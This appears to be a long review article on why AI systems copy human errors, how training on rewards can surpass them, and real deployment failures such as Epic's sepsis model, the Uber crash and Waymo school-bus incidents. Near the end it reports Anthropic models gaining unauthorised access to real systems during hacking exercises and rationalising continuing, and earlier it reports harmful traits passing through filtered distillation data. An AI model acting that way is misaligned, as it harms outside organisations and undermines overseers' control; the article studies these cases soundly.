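of the length that it completes half the time. For leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio was about 0.2, and for people it was 0.04. So the success rate of people falls more slowly as tasks get longer, which Mineault and colleagues attribute to their ability to notice mistakes and recover. There is a simpler explanation, though. People differ in skill, and if some fail even short tasks while others can finish very long ones, the group's success rate will fall slowly whether or not anyone recovers from a mistake.

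To make the hidden processes visible, they propose training models on three new kinds of data. The first is examples generated by mathematical models of thinking that have been fitted to large records of behaviour. The second is records of how people work, such as eye-tracking data or recordings of people thinking aloud. The third is recordings of brain activity while people do the tasks. The large brain-recording collections they surveyed concentrate on vision and language, which AI systems already handle well.

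Their case is weaker for abilities that a program can check automatically. The August 2026 version of the paper uses the ARC-AGI tests as an example of how quickly people adapt to unknown rules while AI models struggle. A month later, GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3. A program can score a game as won or lost, so a model can practise without any record of how people think. It is harder for a program to check whether a reply to a grieving friend was kind, so recordings of people might be more useful there.

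Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting about 500 hours of brain recordings before deciding whether to expand. They based that figure on the size of earlier neuroscience datasets that many researchers reused, because nobody knows how much data a large AI model would need. In small experiments, training on brain activity has improved audio and video models on some tasks involving meaning and social situations. It is still unknown whether the same method would make a large language model better at noticing its own mistakes.

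## Do AI systems copy human mistakes, and can they outgrow them?

Mineault and colleagues would like to use recordings of people at work as training data, but these would include people's mistakes. Most large collections of human writing also contain mistakes, and a language model trained on them may reproduce those mistakes. These imitative errors come from people who wrote what they meant and were wrong, unlike the nonsense phrase, which came from a misread page.

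### Why imitation copies errors

Suppose that 100 people have answered the same question online. Sixty gave the right answer, and forty gave the same wrong one. If a model assigns a probability $q$ to the right answer and the rest to the wrong one, its average training penalty on these answers is

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The penalty is smallest at $q=0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99 per cent would have a penalty of 1.85, because it would have given almost no probability to 40 of the 100 answers. Training would push that 99 per cent back towards 60 per cent.

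The same holds for any number of answers. If a share $p(y)$ of the writers give answer $y$, and the model gives it a probability $q(y)$, the penalty is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term measures how much the writers' answers vary, which the model can't change. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the share of writers who gave each answer, and it is zero only when they match. Neither term depends on which answer is true.

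The model's answer then depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. If the software samples, choosing each answer with its given probability, the model is right 60 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most likely answer, the model is always right. A setting called temperature covers the range in between. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\tau=0.1$, the right answer's probability rises from 60 to 98 per cent.

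Now suppose that the 60 people share a misconception and the other 40 are right. Sampling gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts this to 2 per cent, and always choosing the most likely answer cuts it to zero.

If only 30 out of 100 people know the right answer and the other 70 are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, the most likely answer is still the right one. Imitation can therefore cancel out errors that people make independently, but it entrenches the errors they share.

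A real model's output also depends on the kind of text it is continuing. A medical myth may be common on forums and rare in journals, so a model that can distinguish the two can give different answers in each.

### Broken mirrors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions are meant to distinguish imitative errors, which a model picks up from human writing, from failures to learn. GPT-3 failed to learn multiplication well enough when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. The largest GPT-3 model made an imitative error when it repeated the common superstition that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The smallest version wrote only that a mirror reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it.

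The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person who could use the internet. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. In one open-source family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The derivation predicts this result if larger models learn more accurately what people write.

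Larger models did worse partly for other reasons. Just over half of the questions came from drafts that the researchers had tested on the largest GPT-3 model, dropping those it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well with vague answers. But larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so odd wording can't explain why they did worse on the others.

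The finding that bigger models are less truthful is out of date. Lin and colleagues added scores for several models released soon afterwards, including WebGPT, which could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. These did better, though the best still scored far below humans. The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score from a current model might reflect memorization as much as truthfulness.

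### Mary's ace

Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an experiment, 60 per cent of people wrongly said yes. Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. This is a real case of the shared misconception in the worked example. A model that perfectly imitated these people and chose the most likely answer would always get the question wrong.

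According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first sentence as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match the first answer, so they discard the second too early. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a software version of this theory to generate 383 logic problems for which the theory predicts a particular wrong conclusion. They worded the problems as, for example, an alchemist's notes on imaginary substances, so that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

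They gave the problems to 38 models, the strongest of which included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Models with higher ratings tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacy, with a correlation of 0.36. Ratings did not correlate with how many problems the models got right. The models got 41 per cent right on average, with a range of 19 to 92 per cent.

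A correlation of 0.36 is fairly weak, and many models did not fit the trend. The ratings also come from people's votes, so they might favour models that reason as people do. Such a bias can't fully explain the correlation, because it was 0.49 among the 19 models for which the researchers could use estimates of training computation instead of ratings. The finding that correctness did not improve applies only to problems chosen to provoke fallacies, and reasoning models had only 2,400 tokens to think.

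The order of the premises also mattered, as it does for people. Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises in cases where a model had committed a fallacy. GPT-4.5 then answered correctly in 68 per cent of its cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50 per cent. Premise order makes no difference to what follows logically, though some of these answers might have changed anyway on a second attempt. The researchers don't claim to know why the models resemble people, but they mention two possibilities: stronger models learn from more examples of faulty human reasoning, or later training makes models reason more alike.

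### Old bugs in new code

Programmers correct many of their mistakes, but the faulty versions often remain in a project's public history. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested whether language models reproduce these mistakes. They took 546 bugs that programmers had fixed in Java projects, gave each model the code up to the faulty line, and compared the model's next line with the faulty and corrected versions. In one case, a programmer had typed "p1" instead of "p2", and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

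The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the corrected line or the old bug, as a percentage of the 546 tasks. The last column gives the percentage of each model's buggy lines that were exact copies of the old bug.

| Model | Exact copy of the fix | Exact copy of the bug | Exact copies among buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 17 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 11 | 38 |
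| CodeLlama 13B | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| CodeGen 350M | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 3 | 15 |

GPT-4o reproduced the fix 151 times and the bug 152 times. We would expect a nearly even split like this from a model that had learned both versions from public code and couldn't reliably distinguish the correct one. However, the researchers couldn't inspect the training data, and a model might also make an easy mistake, such as writing "p1" for "p2", without having seen it before.

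The last column is less certain than the other two. The researchers counted a line as buggy if its text was closer to the bug than to the fix. They did not run the code, so they may have misclassified some correct lines. Their categories matched human judgments for 84 per cent of a sample of 300.

Guo and colleagues also generated several candidate lines for each task and picked the one most similar to the others. This kind of majority vote should remove isolated mistakes, but it can't remove a bug that most of the candidates share. Among the selected lines that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version, only about half were closer to the fix, roughly the same as without the vote. All seven models are now old. The researchers noted that reasoning models performed well on these tasks but were too slow to be practical for suggesting code as a programmer types.

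### Gambles and forecasts

Suppose someone gives you $1,000, then offers you either another $500 for certain or a coin toss for another $1,000. Most people take the $500. If they are given $2,000 instead and must either lose $500 for certain or toss a coin to decide whether they lose $1,000, most choose the coin. Both situations offer the same outcomes, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so the choices are inconsistent.

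In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions of this sort to twelve models from 2023 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. On the six questions about preferences, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, newer and larger models answered less like people and were correct more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

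Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all the belief questions rationally but gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Imitating the same body of text can't easily explain this split unless the two kinds of question differ in some relevant way. One possible difference is that a probability question has a correct answer, which textbooks give when they describe the human mistake, while a choice between gambles looks like a matter of taste. Many of these questions are famous, so the models might have recognised them.

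Bini and colleagues suggest another explanation. Large models may have become better at finding statistical truths, while training on human feedback may have made their preferences more human. They did not test either idea. Telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational, which suggests the models could sometimes reason better than they did by default.

### When people grade the answers

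When a company trains a model on human feedback, a second network, the reward model, usually learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts which answers people prefer. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose answer A is fluent but wrong, answer B is correct, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The reward model then learns to score A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

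Next, the company trains the language model to write answers with high scores. To keep it from drifting too far, the company also subtracts a penalty, with a strength $\beta$, for departing from the model's original behaviour. The best possible result under these two pressures multiplies the original odds of A over B by

$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up giving the wrong one 98 per cent of the time. This is the same figure as in the temperature example because the mathematics in both cases turns a small majority into near certainty.

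Actual training rarely reaches this ideal result, and raters don't make the same mistake on every question. The calculation also doesn't measure how much of any real model's error comes from feedback. Bini and colleagues and Richardson and colleagues both mention feedback as a possible cause of human-like errors, but neither group compared the same model with and without it.

Feedback can also correct a popular misconception. Raters who look up whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck can mark down an answer that says it does, however many web pages repeat the superstition. InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA is consistent with this, although other changes to the model may have contributed. Raters are much more likely to miss an error that takes specialist knowledge or hours of checking to find, and they may then reward the answer that sounds better.

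### Learning from another model

Developers often train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a process called distillation. If the existing model repeats a human misconception, its answer becomes an ordinary training example for the new one. Developers can remove the false answers they identify, but research published in *Nature* in April 2026 suggests that filtering may not always be enough.

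Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as an owl, and had it generate sequences of numbers that never mentioned the favourite. They trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers. When asked about its preferences, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

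A more worrying version of the experiment used a teacher model that gave harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teacher's output, but student models trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. The Scientific American article *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* compares a network's weights to strings tied between pins. If two networks start with almost the same arrangement, pulling one of the student's strings towards its position in the teacher also moves other parts of the student towards the teacher. Training on the teacher's random-looking numbers can therefore change the student's answers about animals. In a different network, the same pull would move different parts.

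Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at picking out those associated with a trait. This makes an obvious reference unlikely, though a model may fail to recognise a pattern that still affects its training.

A stronger challenge came in June 2026 from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap way of training a model further, in which the developer freezes each original table of weights $W_0$ and trains only a correction:

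$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. In openly available models, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks. It weakened or vanished at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the surrounding text. Alibaba's Qwen model normally receives a short instruction identifying it as Qwen. One version trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with this instruction, but in only 13 per cent without it. The original model had mentioned them in 9 per cent.

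Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. Their evidence is convincing for the open models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they couldn't test whether the GPT-4.1 result has the same cause. The fragility is only partly reassuring, because if a trait appears only with a certain instruction, a developer who tests the model without that instruction won't find it. Still, a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and none of these experiments shows that a complicated false belief can pass between models through unrelated numbers. The teacher's ordinary answers are a much more obvious route for human mistakes.

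### Better than any of its teachers

Imitation alone can sometimes produce a model that is better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, call this transcendence and prove when it can happen. If $k$ experts contribute equally to the data, and expert $i$ chooses answer $y$ in situation $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$, a perfect imitator learns the average,

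$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x).$$

If the imitator samples from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert unless it samples at a lower temperature.

Suppose three chess players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and otherwise pick at random from 20 legal moves. Each plays the best move about 37 per cent of the time. In any position, averaging their choices gives the best move a probability of about 37 per cent and every other move about 3 per cent. A model that samples from this average is no better than the players, but one that always picks the most likely move never makes a mistake.

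To test this, the researchers trained small networks to predict the moves in games from the website Lichess. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300, and a third from those up to 1,500. The researchers did not give the networks the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The third played no better than the best players it learned from.

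The improvement came from avoiding blunders in a small number of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It played the best move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

The third network failed where the others succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training players and suggest that this is why a vote among them helped less. A player rated 1,000 may be much like a player rated 1,500 who makes extra random slips, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 also reflects knowledge that the weaker player lacks. Averaging can't supply knowledge that is missing from all the games. The researchers claim only that low temperature removes errors, and they report no evidence that it produces new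 reasoning.

### Training on results

A program can learn from the results of its own attempts, without copying people at all. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than Stockfish, previously the leading program. But KataGo's trouble with rings shows that a program trained by self-play can still make serious mistakes of its own.

Training on verifiable rewards applies the same idea to mathematics and programming. If an attempt $y$ earns a reward $R(y)$, say 1 for passing the automatic check and 0 for failing it, training increases

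$$\sum_y q(y)R(y),$$

the average reward of the model's attempts. The writers' shares $p(y)$, which determined the best result under imitation, don't appear in this formula at all.

If 60 per cent of people share a misconception, a model that imitates them will at first be right about four times in ten. Training that rewards answers for passing a correctness check makes whatever led to those right answers more likely. After enough rounds, the model should be right nearly every time, even though most people are still wrong.

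The model must occasionally succeed for this to work. If it finds the right method once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it never tries anything close to the right method, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to strengthen. Imitation therefore remains valuable, because human text gives the model reasonable things to try. Practice on easier problems can then teach it methods that give it a chance of solving harder ones.

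The reward also depends only on what the check tests. A program that compares final answers will accept a correct number reached by faulty reasoning, whereas a proof checker examines every step. If people wrote the reference answers, the check will reward the system for repeating any mistakes they made.

### Errors in the experts' solutions

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came across such mistakes by accident while working on *TheoPhysEval*. In October 2026, they tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from experts in many areas of theoretical physics. A leading specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less, and each had a numerical answer that was very hard to guess. With web access and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27.

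At first, Astra seemed to have got several more wrong. When the researchers and the contributing experts looked again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each case Astra had been right. A model that only reproduced what these experts would have written could not have done this. Using the original solutions as a training signal would have penalised Astra for its correct answers.

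The rechecking may have missed other errors, since the researchers probably looked hardest at problems where Astra and the expert disagreed. If both made the same mistake, Astra's answer would be counted as correct. Some experts had also used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so their answers and Astra's were not always independent. Still, neither point explains how Astra could correct a specialist.

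Other agents made mistakes that look much more like copying. On a problem involving a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a published paper that had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, without making the necessary changes. On another problem, Opus 5.5 used the starting values from a published paper instead of those in the question, a mistake it did not make without web access. Neither paper was wrong, but the agents applied them to problems they didn't fit.

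The problems mostly required known techniques and little originality. As evidence that AI systems can go beyond what people have already worked out, Chandra and colleagues cite AI agents' solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can stop being smooth in a finite time, along with a formal version that a computer can check.

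Nobody had written this proof before, so the system could not have found it by repeating the most common human answer. It presumably built on much human mathematics, and we can't tell from the result how much of the success came from training on verifiable rewards and how much from a long search while it worked on the problem. But the proof shows that a system that starts by learning from people can get further than they have.

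### Research without an answer key

Agents had not made a comparable breakthrough in physics by October. Chandra and colleagues argue that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They stress that these are impressions they couldn't measure.

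The next month, You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, tried to test AI agents on something closer to a whole research project. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. Each agent received only general instructions, like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It had to find the literature, choose a method, carry out the work and write a paper. A program checked the numerical results, and an AI reviewer judged the agent's work and paper against requirements the physicists had written.

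Each agent attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that got the numbers right and the percentage that also met all the essential requirements.

| Model | Right numbers | Right numbers and essential requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 27.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8 | 27.4 |

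Astra did far worse than its 98 per cent on the shorter problems. The lack of an automatic check can't fully explain this, because its numbers were wrong in most attempts and a program could check those. The tasks were also much longer and left far more decisions to the agent. The physicists reported spending about 270 days on each original project, while the agents had at most ten hours, and nobody tested how much a physicist could do in that time.

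The first three rows suggest that progress extends to work that a program can't fully judge. Among attempts with the right numbers, the share that also met the essential requirements rose from about 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. If training had improved only what an automatic check can measure, this share would probably not have risen so much. The requirements may still have been easier to meet than they look, because a paper can meet them all without interesting other physicists.

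The researchers also examined 143 attempts by Astra, at a slightly lower reasoning setting, that the graders had marked as failures. Nine had failed only because of faulty grading. They found a lack of rigour in 48 per cent and a lack of physical intuition in 34 per cent, for example about which source of error in an experiment mattered most. Gaps in knowledge and mistakes in calculation were less common. One typical failure was a circular check, in which the agent tested its result by a method that relied on the same wrong assumption and so confirmed the mistake.

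A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions. For a research paper, a developer would need some other independent judge. Human experts are slow and expensive, and their own solutions in TheoPhysEval contained errors. AI judges are cheaper but have biases. When the researchers replaced the usual reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Opus 5.5, nearly all decisions about Astra stayed the same, but Opus was more lenient towards other Claude models. A company that used such a judge for training could reward models for resembling the judge as well as for good physics.

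## What has gone wrong when such systems were put to work?

An AI agent that botches a physics paper in a test hurts nobody, but similar mistakes in a hospital or on a road can injure people. They are also harder to study there because nobody controlled the conditions. In a few cases, though, investigators had hospital records, sensor logs or complete transcripts and could work out much of what went wrong.

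### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, a much simpler formula than a neural network, but its weights also come from past examples.

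In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or two-thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

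The team also measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team measured 0.63.

Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of each case to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Using antibiotics as an input made the problem worse, because the doctor of a patient on antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. The surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions also revealed the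 doctor's opinion.

A later study of 77,000 patients tested this explanation by removing the later predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. That fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53 per cent, little better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

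Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the 2021 study had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, and that hospitals should tune the model to their own needs. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would also miss more cases, and no threshold changes the AUC. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

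Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a newer, internationally agreed definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they compared the model with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so the new version does much more than follow the doctors.

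Doctors in that study could see the alerts, which may have changed whom they tested and treated. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores. By the same definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for lactate, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The new version may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

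False alarms also remain common. Wong and colleagues calculated that, at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Another study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that a sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged over whole hospital stays but only 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately.

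The right threshold also varies from place to place. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could easily miss many patients or give its staff more alerts than they could handle. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

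### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

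The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving |
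| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its previous positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the previous positions. It had several seconds of readings of one object crossing the road, but kept treating it as a new object.

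The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified the woman as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in emergencies, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

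Those limits capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second squared each second. Within them, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour would need about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. So a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough time to stop.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The agency also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made that braking available again and changed its software to keep an object's history when it reclassified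 the object.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after one of its cars drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then checked the cameras on its own buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. By early December the district had videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 20 times since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

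Waymo reported in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that in some circumstances a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo also mentioned features designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If one of those features set the cars moving, the fault was a conflict between two rules rather than a failure to notice the bus.

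Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025 and said they now handled school buses better than human drivers. It also declined a request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A January 2026 case in Austin shows why each incident needs a careful look. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

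The car recognised that it needed help, which Bhatia's puzzle network could not do, but the human gave it the wrong answer. A better design might have refused to drive on while the car's sensors still detected a stop arm, but this failure is very different from simply ignoring the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry is not a finding that the update failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

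Unusual situations other than school buses have also caused trouble. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars because, according to NHTSA, they might drive into standing water on faster roads. It also recalled cars that year because, according to another NHTSA notice, they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases the company restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent repair.

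Waymo says that, despite these faults, its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also said in December 2025 that nobody had reported an injury connected with the school-bus fault. Both claims are Waymo's own, but they are compatible with the school district's videos, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still handle one uncommon situation badly.

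### Old news and wrong sources

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) with questions about the news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged the answers in 14 languages.

AI assistants gave answers with at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of cases, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The most common problems, affecting 31 per cent of answers, concerned sources, for example when an assistant attributed a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. A fifth of the answers had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

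A language model may give outdated answers because its training data stop at some date, and whoever held an office then may have left it since. A search can fix this, but only if the assistant runs one, finds a recent page and uses it instead of what the model learned in training. An assistant that names the wrong office-holder may therefore be able to explain how governments work but have no reliable way to tell today's date.

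The sourcing problems seem to depend heavily on how each company built its product. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers, but in less than 25 per cent for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the average for those three was about 17 per cent. A general inability of language models to understand the news would not easily explain such a large difference.

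An answer can also contain a wrong attribution and be otherwise accurate, so the 45 per cent is not the share of answers that misinformed people about events. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want regulators to act and assistants to credit them properly. But their journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misquotes them.

The figures date from 2025, and all four companies have changed their products since. The report found progress since an earlier BBC study but concluded that assistants were still not a reliable way to get the news. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, which would show how much newer models have reduced the problem.

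### Models that took real systems for a simulation

AI companies test their models' hacking skills in exercises where the model has to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. In four such exercises, models from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

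In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. It withdrew much of that explanation in a fuller assessment in September, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

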